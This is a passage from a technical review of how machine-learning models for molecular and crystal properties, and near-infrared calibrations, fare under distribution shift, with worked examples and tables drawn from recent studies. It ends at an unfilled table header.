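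Antoniuk and colleagues then pretrained Chemprop on one QM9 property and trained it further on another. Pretraining improved out-of-range predictions when the two properties were strongly correlated and worsened them when the correlation was below 0.35. The pretraining used every molecule in QM9, including those held out for the second property. When two properties are strongly correlated, the labels for one can be used to partly predict the labels for the other, so the benefit may come more from that information than from the model learning more about chemistry.

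Tuning helped with some of the simpler properties. The best of 50 random settings for Chemprop lowered the out-of-range error by 60% for density and 23% for the heat of formation. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the team chose the best setting by its error on the same held-out molecules.

Adding extreme molecules to the training set improved Chemprop's predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties, all but the dipole moment. Even a few thousand of these molecules helped. But this removes the shift rather than making the model better at handling it, and a chemist who already had such molecules would need the model less.

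### Selecting on labels that contain noise

BOOM also includes 4,200 measured values of lipophilicity, which describes how a compound divides between an oily liquid and water. The RMSE rose from 0.46 in range to 1.05 out of range for Chemprop, and from 0.47 to 0.96 for MoLFormer. Because measurements contain random errors, splitting a data set by measured values can itself increase the RMSE.

Suppose two substances have true values of 4 and 6, and each measurement is either 1 too high or 1 too low. The measurements are then 3 and 5 for the first substance, and 5 and 7 for the second. Only measurements up to 5 are used for training. For the first substance, the model learns the average of 3 and 5, which is 4. For the second, the training set contains only the 5, so the model learns to predict 5, which is 2 below the held-out measurement of 7.

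Half of that error is noise in the test label, since even a prediction of 6, the true value, would miss by 1. The other half comes from the split, which removed the high measurement from training and kept the low one. The second substance always has the label 5 in the training set and 7 in the test set. The split has therefore changed P(Y|X), which is a concept shift, even though the underlying chemistry is the same.

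The effect is largest near the cutoff. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, a substance whose true value lies exactly at the cutoff has training labels that average 0.8τ below it and test labels that average 0.8τ above it. Even a model that learned perfectly from the training labels would predict a value 1.6τ below the average test label. A substance far above the cutoff has no measurements in training, so its error has other causes. With two independent measurements of each substance, one could avoid the problem by using the first to split the data and the second as the label for training and testing. The second substance's training labels would then average 6 again.

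Computed labels have no measurement error, but anything the input leaves out acts like noise. For example, a molecule's dipole moment depends on its shape, which a list of atoms and bonds does not determine. Suppose such an input determines 79% of the variance in the labels, about the share that Chemprop captures within the training range, and that everything is normally distributed. For molecules with labels two standard deviations above the mean, the best possible predictions would then average only 0.79 × 2 = 1.58 standard deviations above it, even if the training set included the extremes. Part of the flattening in BOOM's plots may therefore come from choosing test molecules by their labels, although GotenNet, which receives distances between atoms, also did badly on extreme dipole moments.

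### Fine-tuning that keeps earlier knowledge

Pretraining on energies and forces gives better results than pretraining on text, provided that the network doesn't lose what it learned. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, started from a network that had learned to predict the DFT energies of molecules and materials and the forces on their atoms. They adapted it to the eight QM9 properties, using splits that follow BOOM, in three ways:

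- Ordinary fine-tuning attaches a new output layer for the property and adjusts the whole network.
- Linear probing freezes the pretrained part, which turns a molecule into features, and trains only the new output layer.
- Multi-task fine-tuning adjusts the whole network but keeps the old output layer as well, and continues to train it on energies and forces from a collection of organic molecules called SPICE2. The features then have to serve both tasks.

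The table gives the average reduction in error compared with the same network trained from scratch.

| Method | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| linear probing | −37% | 7.8% |
| multi-task fine-tuning | 17.3% | 17.1% |

For the LUMO energy and the dipole moment, ordinary fine-tuning made the out-of-range error larger than training from scratch did, by 3.8% and 8.7%.

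Zhang and colleagues conclude that multi-task fine-tuning leaves no discernible gap in generalization. This is true of the percentage gains, but the out-of-range error was still 1.7 to 7.5 times the in-range error, depending on the property. Reducing both errors by the same percentage leaves their ratio unchanged, and the average ratio was about 4.3, compared with 4.2 for training from scratch. GotenNet's average ratio on these eight properties was only 2.8, but its out-of-range error was higher on seven of them, because a low ratio can simply reflect a larger in-range error.

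Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning to "representation collapse", a loss of the chemical distinctions in the pretrained features. Before fine-tuning, atoms clustered by element and number of bonded neighbours. Afterwards, nitrogen and oxygen atoms began to mix. An index of cluster overlap rose to 6.2 times its original value, compared with 1.3 times under multi-task fine-tuning.

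They also used a distance based on optimal transport to measure how far the features moved during training on the LUMO energy. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of out-of-range molecules further (6.54) than those of in-range molecules (3.75), even though the training set contained no out-of-range molecules. Multi-task fine-tuning moved both less, by 1.97 for out-of-range molecules and 1.49 for in-range molecules.

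Training on forces at the same time as the property seems to help in its own right, so collapse is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, but its average out-of-range gain was less than half that of the new method, although it had the lowest out-of-range errors of all for the HOMO energy and the dipole moment. In another test, the team trained a network on a property and on forces together, starting from random weights. This network had no previously learned features to lose, and its out-of-range error was still lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

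The additional data must also suit the task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SPICE2 with data on inorganic materials, catalysts or metal-organic frameworks, the out-of-range error rose by 18% to 22% on average. The in-range error barely changed, so the problem would not have shown up on an ordinary test set. When predicting the gap with suitable data, the method roughly matched the out-of-range error of a network trained from scratch while using 1/128 of the labeled training molecules.

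### Predicting from differences

Bilinear transduction predicts a molecule's property from a known molecule, called the anchor, and the difference between the two, rather than directly from the molecule itself. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) introduced the method, and *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to molecules and solids.

Each molecule is a list x of chemical descriptors. During training, the model takes pairs of molecules and learns to predict the higher label from the lower-valued molecule and the difference between the two lists. For a new molecule, it looks for an anchor x_a such that the difference Δ = x − x_a resembles a difference between two training molecules. The prediction is

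$$\hat{y} = f(\Delta) \cdot g(x_a)$$

where f and g are networks that each produce a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the training inputs run from 0 to 10, so the highest training label is 100. The new input is 13. With 8 as the anchor, the difference is 5. Training included the anchor 8 and the difference 5, but never together, because 8 + 5 is more than 10. The rule can be written as (x_a + Δ)² = x_a² + 2Δx_a + Δ², which has the required form with f(Δ) = (1, 2Δ, Δ²) and g(x_a) = (x_a², x_a, 1). If the networks have learned f and g, the prediction is 64 + 80 + 25 = 169, which is 13². The method fails if the true rule does not have this form, or if a new molecule differs from every anchor in a way not seen in training.

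Segal and colleagues held out the 5% of examples with the highest values. Errors are mean absolute errors, and "precision" is the share of the model's top candidates that really belong at the top.

| Data set | Error, Chemprop | Error, transduction | Precision, Chemprop | Precision, transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (solubility) | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
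| Lipophilicity | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BACE (binding to an enzyme) | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The FreeSolv result is the only one of the four in which the predictions clearly went past the training range and the choice of candidates clearly improved. Segal and colleagues report that precision for molecules rose by a factor of 1.5, but almost all of that increase comes from FreeSolv, whose top 5% holds only about 32 molecules. On BACE, the error fell by 29%, but 94% of the proposed candidates were still wrong.

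For solids, the method had the lowest error in 10 of 12 tests. It did especially well on the bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of materials in one large database, where its precision was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the best older method. But for elastic anisotropy, its precision was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for an older method.

### Longer chains and the way the property is read out

Large molecules can have extreme property values simply because of their size, so a model must correctly predict how a property grows with size. In *Coupled-cluster molecular properties across the main group that extrapolate beyond training size*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network called HARP on molecules of at most 24 atoms. The labels came from coupled-cluster theory, which is more accurate than DFT but requires much more computation. They tested HARP on chains of one to eight thiophene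 rings (four carbon atoms and one sulphur atom each), with up to 58 atoms per chain.

The longest chain has 6.4 times as many atoms as the shortest but about 12 times the polarizability, because electrons can move along the whole chain. The usual readout adds up or averages values that depend only on each atom's immediate surroundings. The inner rings of a long chain all have the same surroundings, so each extra ring adds the same amount to a sum and leaves an average almost unchanged. Neither a sum nor an average can therefore reproduce a property that grows faster than the chain.

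HARP instead predicts a correction to the molecule's Hamiltonian, a matrix that describes the energies of its electrons and how they move between atoms. Solving the equations defined by this matrix gives orbitals, which can extend over the whole molecule and are used to calculate the polarizability. Each correction depends only on nearby atoms, but the orbitals depend on all the atoms in the molecule.

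HARP's polarizabilities stayed within 1.3% of the coupled-cluster values up to six rings (44 atoms), the longest chain for which the team could feasibly run the reference calculation. To isolate the effect of the readout, He and colleagues compared two models that both correct the same, cruder DFT calculation. The model that predicts a Hamiltonian stayed within 4.3% of the reference up to five rings. The model that predicts the polarizability directly was off by 21% at five rings, and its predictions moved closer to the uncorrected DFT values as the chains grew.

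This is strong evidence that the readout caused the growing error, at least for this family of molecules. But HARP starts from a DFT calculation on each new chain, which helps it extrapolate because the calculation already includes the effect of the chain's full length. The test also combines two shifts, since the chains are an unfamiliar category and the longest ones probably have polarizabilities above the training range.

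He and colleagues argue that no amount of training data would fix a readout that only adds up or averages local contributions. They accept that networks in which distant atoms can influence each other directly do not have this limit, but such networks would have to learn from small molecules alone how properties grow with size.

HARP was less accurate for the optical gap, the energy needed to excite the molecule. Its predictions fell further below the coupled-cluster values as the number of rings grew, and the difference reached 3.4% at five rings. The coupled-cluster values are about 1 electronvolt above the measured energies, so a model that extrapolates them accurately can still be far from the measured ones.

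## Crystals with elements, structures or energy ranges held out

Most experiments on distribution shift in crystals use the formation energy as the label. It is the energy of a material relative to that of the pure elements it contains, per atom:

$$E_f = \frac{1}{N}\left(E_{total} - \sum_i n_i e_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of atoms in the crystal's repeating unit, n_i is how many of them are element i, and e_i is the energy per atom of that element in its pure form. Suppose the repeating unit of a compound has one atom of A and one of B, with a total energy of −10 electronvolts (eV), and the pure elements have energies of −3 and −5 eV per atom. The formation energy is then (−10 + 8)/2 = −1 eV per atom. A negative value means the compound is lower in energy than its separate elements, although another compound of the same elements may be lower still.

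The DFT values used as labels are not exact either. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, compared the formation energies of the same metallic compounds in three DFT databases. The databases typically differed by 0.006 to 0.008 eV per atom, but a few large disagreements raised the average difference to between 0.016 and 0.030 eV per atom. The best of fourteen general-purpose models had an average error of 0.018 eV per atom on such compounds. An error of about 0.02 eV per atom is therefore hard to distinguish from the disagreement between databases, but most of the errors under shift are at least several times larger.

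### Held-out elements

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 700 tests of category shift on three databases, each containing between 76,000 and about a million crystals. In each test, one group of materials was removed from training and used as the test set. The group was every material with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain type of symmetry. The models included random forests, boosted trees and a language model that takes text descriptions of crystals. ALIGNN, a graph network that uses the angles between bonds as well as the bonds themselves, was the most accurate on random splits.

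On the Materials Project, one of the three databases, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements. Boosted trees reached that level for 68%.

An R² of 0.95 still allows a large increase in error. ALIGNN's R² on a random split was 0.996, which leaves 0.4% of the label variance unexplained. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5%, so if the labels in both test sets have the same spread, the RMSE is 3.5 times as large. With a standard deviation of 1 eV per atom, the RMSE would be 0.22 eV per atom. The result is good evidence that models capture the main trends for most unseen elements, but it doesn't show that they are as accurate on those elements as on familiar ones.

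ALIGNN failed most clearly on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine, so the model did worse than always predicting the mean of the test labels. Its predictions for hydrogen and oxygen compounds were systematically too high, but their correlations with the true values were 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, so it could still rank these compounds to some extent.

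Li and colleagues found only a weak link between a test's R² and the number of training materials. A strong attraction for electrons did not explain the failures either, because sulphur, chlorine and bromine also attract electrons strongly, and their tests all had an R² above 0.96.

To look for the cause, they trained a second set of boosted trees to predict the errors of the first. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, to find which features contributed most to the predicted errors. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, features describing a material's composition contributed much more than those describing its structure. The team concludes that the problem is mainly chemical, because the relation between composition and energy in these compounds differs too much from that in the training data.

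This analysis does not fully separate the two causes. The first model never saw the held-out element, so most of its large errors are on compounds containing that element, and these are easiest to recognise by their composition. The second model could therefore base its correction on composition even if unusual structures caused part of the error.

### How a model can predict for an element it has never seen

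ALIGNN can make useful predictions for an unseen element because its input describes elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. Chlorine's description resembles those of fluorine and bromine, even if the training data contain no chlorine compounds. The language model receives each element as a separate text symbol. It was fairly accurate on random splits but did worst on most of the held-out elements.

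Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, tested this explanation by changing only the description of the elements in ALIGNN. The average error on held-out oxygen compounds rose from 0.75 eV per atom with the usual description to 2.83 eV per atom with one-hot encoding, in which every element has its own unrelated input.

Even a network given only the positions of the atoms, with no information about elements, had a lower error (0.92) than one using one-hot encoding. The same was true in five of the six tests. A likely reason is that no training example constrains the one-hot weights for the new element, so they add an arbitrary amount to the prediction. No single description was best for every element.

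Even a small data set can be enough to make predictions for a held-out element if the elements are similar. When Li and colleagues used only compounds of the six metals from chromium to copper, about 1,200 structures, boosted trees had an R² of 0.87 to 0.93, depending on which metal was held out, compared with 0.93 on a random split. Holding out a whole row of the periodic table was harder, but ALIGNN's R² was 0.95 to 0.97 for the fourth, fifth and sixth rows. It did worst on the first row, which contains hydrogen, and the second, which contains oxygen and fluorine.

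### Held-out symmetries

Holding out symmetries reduced accuracy less than holding out elements. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups by the ways a crystal can be rotated, reflected or shifted without changing. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every space group that Li and colleagues held out, and above 0.98 for 88% of them.

Crystals in different space groups can have very similar structures. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly along one direction changes its symmetry but barely moves its atoms, so removing all cubic crystals from training can leave many near-copies behind. To make the test harder, the team also grouped crystals by their resemblance to known structure types. ALIGNN's R² stayed above 0.95 for every type tested except the Heusler type, a family of alloys, where R² was 0.86 but the average error was only 0.08 eV per atom.

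*MAT-PREF* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) also found that a language model could handle new structure types, in a different task. The model had to choose which element to substitute into a crystal to reach a stated goal, such as the lowest formation energy. After training, it correctly answered 71.6% of questions about three held-out structure families and 65.2% of questions about new crystals from familiar families. The second test had only 89 questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

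### Measuring what the training data cover

Li and colleagues explain the many good results by saying that most held-out materials were not really unfamiliar to the models. They measured this in four steps:

1. The trained model's features, or the descriptors used by the tree models, represent each material as a list of numbers.
2. A method called UMAP turns these lists into points on a two-dimensional map, trying to keep similar materials close together.
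3. A small bell curve on each training material gives the density of training data at any point on the map.
4. A test material counts as covered if the density at its position is above 0.001.

| Held-out group | Database | Share covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| magnesium compounds | JARVIS | 76% | much lower R² for the uncovered ones |
| oxygen compounds | JARVIS | 13% | R² above 0.9 if covered, near 0 if not |
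| hydrogen compounds | OQMD | 13% | R² of 0.8 if covered |
| materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | error below that on a random test set |
| materials with an element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% | good overall |

All five groups are category shifts by definition, but only the oxygen and hydrogen compounds lie mostly outside the region the training data cover. A held-out split therefore does not show that a model can extrapolate unless someone also checks where the test data lie.

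The density predicts the average error for a group of materials better than the error for a single material. Average error tended to fall as density rose, but some materials in dense regions still had large errors. A two-dimensional map also distorts distances, and the cut-off of 0.001 is a matter of choice.

The features may also be misleading. A network trained without oxygen compounds may represent an oxide much like some other compound and place it in a dense region by mistake. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) gives some evidence for this. It tested whether 15 detectors could use the features of trained graph networks to flag held-out groups of crystals, such as nitrides or cubic crystals. The tests combined five properties, four networks and 15 ways of grouping the materials. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance.

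This poor result is partly what one would expect if many of the groups were covered. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's error on the held-out group was no higher than on familiar materials, so there was no loss of accuracy to detect. Among the other 153, detection improved as the error grew, and the relative increase in error explained 45% of the variation in the best detector's AUROC.

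But for three of the five properties, even a classifier trained with labels for the held-out group could not separate those materials from the rest using the features. This is surprising, because the networks receive the element of every atom as input. Yu and colleagues suggest that the networks discard details of composition and symmetry that they don't need to predict the property. A material can then look familiar because the network has lost the information that makes it different. This loss is harmless if the information is irrelevant to the property, but it would hide the shift if the information mattered for the new group.

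### More data compared with relevant data

Training on more materials usually reduces error, and it did so for the groups that Li and colleagues classed as covered. However, ALIGNN's error on fluorine compounds in the Materials Project increased when the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 fluorine-free materials. For hydrogen compounds in OQMD, the largest of the three databases, the error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials.

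Longer training had a similar effect. For fluorine compounds in JARVIS, the error of boosted trees fell for the first 20 rounds of training and rose after that, while the error on fluorine-free materials continued to fall.

The reason is probably that the extra materials contain no direct information about the missing element. They help the model fit patterns among the other elements more closely, including patterns that do not hold for hydrogen or fluorine. When the model was trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials in OQMD, its errors on hydrogen compounds were centred near zero. With more training data, its predictions became systematically too high. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training region but have not identified the root cause.

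Adding a few materials that contain the missing element to the training set helps far more. Zhao and Li tested this six times, holding out platinum, iodine, boron, hydrogen, oxygen, or the group of fluorine, chlorine and bromine. Adding two structures reduced the average error by more than 75% for hydrogen and for the fluorine group. With ten structures, the error was below 0.2 eV per atom in all six tests, and the choice of element description mattered much less. For oxygen, the gap between the best and worst of three descriptions shrank from about 2.5 eV to 0.05 eV.

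Li and colleagues had mentioned that simple linear corrections can remove systematic errors of this kind. Zhao and Li tested this by fitting a straight-line correction to the same ten structures, without retraining the network. The correction lowered the error for hydrogen from 1.62 to 0.59 eV, but retraining lowered it to 0.14 eV. The network therefore learned more from the ten structures than how far off its predictions were on average.

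*Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* (2026) reports a similar gain for molybdenum alloys. A pretrained model's average energy error fell from 0.077 to 0.020 eV per atom when the fine-tuning data included some examples of the added element instead of none.

### Both shifts in one set of layered compounds

The 700 tests held out categories of input, not ranges of the label. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, tested both on the same property and the same data set. They used 9,024 layered compounds, each made of a host material with atoms of another element between its layers. Graphite with lithium between its sheets is one example. The set combines 188 host structures with 48 inserted elements, and the team divided it in four ways:

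- **Random:** the test compounds resemble the training compounds.
- **New hosts:** no test host occurs in training, but the test energies lie within the training range.
- **New energies:** the training energies lie between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom, and the test energies lie outside that range.
- **Both:** if any compound of a host has an energy of −2.6 or below, or 0.4 or above, all compounds of that host go into the test set.

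They compared two methods. The first ("end-to-end") trains all of CGCNN, a graph network for crystals, on the formation energies. The second freezes three pretrained networks and trains only a simple regressor on their combined features. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the test labels, which can be calculated from the RMSE and R².

| Split | End-to-end: RMSE | R² | Frozen features: RMSE | R² | Spread of test labels |
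|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.063 | 0.993 | 0.055 | 0.995 | about 0.8 |
| new hosts | 0.120 | 0.955 | 0.099 | 0.969 | 0.56 |
| new energies | 0.378 | 0.914 | 0.205 | 0.975 | 1.30 |
| both | 0.308 | 0.918 | 0.199 | 0.966 | 1.08 |

For the end-to-end network, new hosts multiplied the RMSE by 1.9 and new energies multiplied it by 6. With frozen features, the factors were 1.8 and 3.7. This is fairly direct evidence that label-range shift raised the error more than category shift did on these compounds, but the order could change with a wider range of training energies or with hosts less like those in training.

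Compounds with extreme energies might also be harder to predict even when similar ones occur in training. The random split limits how much this can explain. If such compounds make up a tenth of the data, their RMSE in the random split can be at most about 0.063/√0.1 = 0.20, because a larger error on them alone would push the overall RMSE above 0.063. That is well below the end-to-end network's 0.378.

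Sugiura and Mizoguchi repeated the experiment with the Fermi energy, the highest energy that electrons occupy at absolute zero. The end-to-end network's RMSE was 0.38 eV on the random split, 0.61 eV for new hosts and 1.52 eV for new values. Using frozen features lowered the error for new values to 1.27 eV, a 16% reduction, compared with 46% for formation energy.

### Why frozen features may help

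The three frozen networks learned their features from a large collection of small molecules on metal and other surfaces. Sugiura and Mizoguchi averaged the features over the atoms in each crystal and passed them to a support vector regressor. It predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2\right)$$

where x is the list of features for the new material, x_i is the list for training material i, and b, α_i and γ are constants. Each training material adds a bell-shaped bump around its own position, with a height α_i that can be positive or negative.

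The sum of these bumps, unlike a random forest's prediction, can exceed the highest training label and keep rising a little way beyond the training data. But far from every training material, all the exponentials are close to zero, so the prediction returns to the constant b. Sugiura and Mizoguchi accept that the method works only if the new material is not too far from the training materials. They also tried ridge regression, whose predictions continue in a straight line at any distance. It was somewhat less accurate for formation energy but slightly better for Fermi energies outside the training range (1.23 against 1.27).

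They attribute the advantage to freezing the features, which prevents end-to-end training from shaping them to fit the range of the training labels. Multi-task fine-tuning on BOOM somewhat supports this idea, because it kept a pretrained network from losing its earlier knowledge.

The comparison changes several things at once, though. It sets three networks against one, and the final prediction averages four regressors. Sugiura and Mizoguchi found that combining the networks worked better than using a single one, so part of the gain may come from the combination. But combining networks would probably help on ordinary data too, and the gain on the random split was only 13%. The larger gain on new energies is therefore moderate evidence that part of the benefit is specific to label-range shift.

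With new hosts, the model using frozen features made its largest errors on compounds based on graphite and on layers of yttrium and oxygen (Y₂O₂). Sugiura and Mizoguchi attribute the Y₂O₂ errors to a lack of yttrium compounds in the data set. Lithium was absent from the pretraining data but common among the layered compounds, and the model predicted lithium compounds well. Examples from the task itself therefore seem to matter more than whether the element appeared in pretraining.

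Carbon was common in both data sets, so a missing element cannot explain the errors on graphite. Graphite was the only electrically neutral host, and its electrons spread across whole sheets instead of staying near particular atoms. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and each is based on a single kind of host.

### When RMSE and R² disagree

With frozen features, the RMSE was twice as high for new energies as for new hosts (0.205 against 0.099), but R² was slightly better (0.975 against 0.969). The reason is the spread of the test labels. Their standard deviation follows from the two scores:

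$$s = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}$$

This gives 0.56 eV for the new hosts and 1.30 eV for the new energies. The end-to-end network's scores give almost the same values, 0.57 and 1.29, as expected, because both methods were tested on the same compounds.

The energies in the second test are spread more than twice as widely as the new-host labels because they come from both ends of the distribution, separated by a gap of 1.8 eV. A model can get much of its R² on this test just by telling the two ends apart, so BOOM scores each end separately. With the wider spread, the RMSE of 0.099 on new hosts would have given an R² of 0.994, and with the narrower spread, the RMSE of 0.205 on new energies would have given 0.87.

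RMSE is the better measure for comparing the loss of accuracy here, since both tests use the same property in the same unit. By R², the frozen-feature method appears to handle new energies at least as well as new hosts, although its typical error is twice as large on new energies.

### Why the combined split looks easier

The end-to-end network had an RMSE of 0.378 when only the energies were new and 0.308 when the hosts were new too. The two tests use different thresholds, so the lower error does not mean that adding a second shift made the task easier.

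Training energies can span 3.0 eV in the combined split, from −2.6 to 0.4 eV, compared with 1.8 eV in the split by energy alone. A compound at −3.0 eV is therefore at most about 0.4 eV beyond the training range in the combined split and 1.3 eV beyond it in the energy-only split. Compounds between −2.6 and −1.7 eV may be in the training set of the combined split, but they are all in the test set of the energy-only split.

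The combined test set also includes many compounds with ordinary energies, because a single compound with an extreme energy puts all the others with the same host into the test set. Suppose half of the test compounds lie within the training range and have the same RMSE as in the new-host split, 0.120. The other half would then need an RMSE of 0.42 to produce the overall 0.308. The error on compounds with both a new host and an energy outside the training range could therefore be higher than 0.378, even though the overall error is lower.

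A fairer test would use the same energy thresholds throughout and report separate errors for familiar hosts with familiar energies, new hosts with familiar energies, familiar hosts with new energies, and new hosts with new energies. The difference between the last two would show how much error the new hosts add when the energies are also new.

### From the 2018 to the 2021 Materials Project

Databases also change as researchers add new materials. *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (Li, DeCost and colleagues, 2022) tested an ALIGNN model trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project on 5,539 alloys of 34 metals that appeared only in the 2021 version. Its RMSE was 0.747 eV per atom, compared with 0.052 on a random split. Boosted trees had a higher error on the random split (0.137) but a lower one on the new alloys (0.537).

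Sugiura and Mizoguchi tested on the same new alloys but trained only on the 2,261 alloys of these metals in the 2018 version. The training energies reach 1.575 eV per atom, while the test energies reach 4.416 eV per atom. The table divides the test alloys at 1.575 eV per atom.

| Method | RMSE up to 1.575 eV | RMSE above 1.575 eV | RMSE overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| end-to-end network | 0.332 | 2.778 | 0.876 |
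| standard descriptors with a simple regressor | 0.240 | 2.262 | 0.702 |
| frozen features with the same regressor | 0.151 | 0.881 | 0.296 |

Frozen features reduced the error above 1.575 eV by 68% compared with the end-to-end network. Most of this improvement comes from the pretrained features, because the simple regressor alone achieves little of it (middle row).

A small part of the test largely determines these results. For each method, the three errors are consistent only if about 8.6% of the alloys, or some 480, lie above 1.575 eV. These alloys account for 87% of the end-to-end network's total squared error.

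The end-to-end network's RMSE of 2.778 probably arose mainly because it failed to distinguish high-energy alloys from lower-energy ones, not because it had to predict beyond the training range. A model that predicted 1.575 for every alloy above that value would never be off by more than 2.84 eV, and its RMSE would almost certainly be well below 2.778. The end-to-end network must therefore have predicted much lower energies for most of these alloys, well inside the training range.

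The earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Li, DeCost and colleagues trained their ALIGNN model on 60,000 of the 69,239 materials in the 2018 version. Energies in that version reach 4.389 eV, so the training range probably covered nearly all of the new values. The model still predicted negative formation energies for some of the high-energy alloys. Its large errors began at about 0.5 eV, well within the range of the training alloys. It also made reasonably good predictions for 1,045 new alloys in one space group, although their energies were far outside the range of the only four training alloys with that symmetry.

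The badly predicted alloys had unusual structures. Most contained three metals and belonged to a single space group, with strongly distorted crystals in which each atom had few neighbours. In a UMAP plot, they formed a cluster away from the training alloys. ALIGNN's failure therefore came mainly from a category shift, while Sugiura and Mizoguchi's models faced both a category shift and a label-range shift. Their experiment on layered compounds is better evidence about label range, because they held out energies without also choosing new hosts.

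Adding a small number of the unfamiliar alloys to the training set removed much of the error. When Li, DeCost and colleagues added 50 from the isolated cluster, a random forest's average error on the new alloys fell from 0.38 to 0.13 eV per atom. Adding 50 chosen at random from all the new alloys lowered it only to 0.27. Choosing the alloys on which three different models disagreed most worked slightly better than using the map, and it required no DFT calculations before the team chose.

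## The same substance in another form: new instruments, measured values and notations

A crystal with an unfamiliar element is also an unfamiliar material, so a model's error on it can have several causes. Form shift is easier to isolate because researchers can scan one sample on two instruments or write one molecule in two notations. Any systematic difference between the model's predictions must come from the form.

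### One corn sample, several spectrometers

Near-infrared spectroscopy measures how strongly a sample absorbs light at many wavelengths just beyond the visible range. A model called a calibration uses this spectrum to estimate a property of the sample, such as its moisture content.

Two public data sets show the effect of changing the instrument. In one, three spectrometers scanned the same 80 corn samples at 700 wavelengths. In the other, two spectrometers scanned the same 655 pharmaceutical tablets at 650 wavelengths. A corn sample has the same moisture whichever instrument scans it, so the labels stay fixed.

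The usual calibration method is partial least squares (PLS). Neighbouring wavelengths carry nearly the same information, so PLS combines the readings into a few weighted sums and fits the label to those. The result is a linear model with one weight b_j for the absorbance x_j at each wavelength:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{700} b_j x_j$$

Suppose the weights add up to 15 and a new instrument reads 0.1 higher at every wavelength. Every prediction then rises by 1.5, although no sample has changed. An offset of 0.1 is realistic, since two instruments differed by about that much across the whole band for one corn sample plotted in *Improved Principal Component Analysis (IPCA)* (2023).

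Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *PLS Subspace-Based Calibration Transfer for Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Quantitative Analysis*, predicted corn moisture with an RMSE of 0.010 on the instrument that supplied the training spectra and 1.419 on another. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *BDSER-InceptionNet*, found corresponding errors of 0.045 and 1.565. The moisture labels in their test have a standard deviation of 0.30, so always predicting the mean would have given about a fifth of the error that the old calibration gave on the new instrument.

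Most of the error on the tablets was a constant offset. On the new instrument, Chen and colleagues' PLS calibration had an RMSE of 17.18 and a mean absolute error of 16.85. RMSE and mean absolute error are equal only when all errors have the same size. Here they were close, so nearly every tablet was off by a similar amount, presumably in the same direction. Subtracting that amount would leave an RMSE of about √(17.18² − 16.85²) = 3.35, not far above the 2.66 on the original instrument.

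The corn spectra differ in a more complicated way. Multiplicative signal correction removes each spectrum's offset and scale, and needs no samples scanned on both instruments. It did not reduce the error. The percentages in Zhao and colleagues' paper imply an RMSE of about 1.42 before the correction and 1.43 after it. Instruments can also differ in their wavelength scale, detector response, bandwidth and optics, as Serva, Calore and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems*.

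### Direct and piecewise direct standardisation

Direct standardisation converts spectra from the new instrument into the form the old one would have recorded:

1. Choose a few transfer samples and scan each on both instruments. This gives two tables, X_old and X_new, with one row per sample and one column per wavelength.
2. Find a matrix F that makes X_new F as close as possible to X_old.
3. Scan an unknown sample on the new instrument, multiply its spectrum by F, and give the result to the old calibration.

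None of these steps uses the labels of the transfer samples, and the samples don't have to be corn. *Graph-based calibration transfer* (2020) used three glass standards in most of its experiments.

The method's weakness is that F has too many entries for the transfer samples to determine. With 700 wavelengths, F has 490,000 entries, but 30 transfer samples provide only 21,000 readings. Many different matrices fit those readings perfectly, so the method needs an extra rule, such as preferring small entries, to choose one.

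Piecewise direct standardisation reduces the number of entries to estimate. For each wavelength on the old instrument, it fits a regression using only the readings at that wavelength and its nearest neighbours on the new one. A window of five wavelengths leaves about 3,500 entries to estimate and sets the rest to zero. The method suits small shifts in the wavelength scale. The readings are 2 nanometres apart, so even a window of three contains a peak that shifts from 1,400 nanometres on the old instrument to 1,402 on the new one.

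Slope and bias correction adjusts the predictions and leaves the spectra unchanged. It fits a straight line from the old calibration's predictions on the new instrument to the true labels, so it needs labels.

Chen and colleagues compared these corrections with a neural network that they trained on the old instrument and fine-tuned on the new one. All columns except the last use PLS, and the numbers are RMSEs.

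| Label (new instrument) | Old instrument | New, uncorrected | Direct | Piecewise direct | Slope and bias | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
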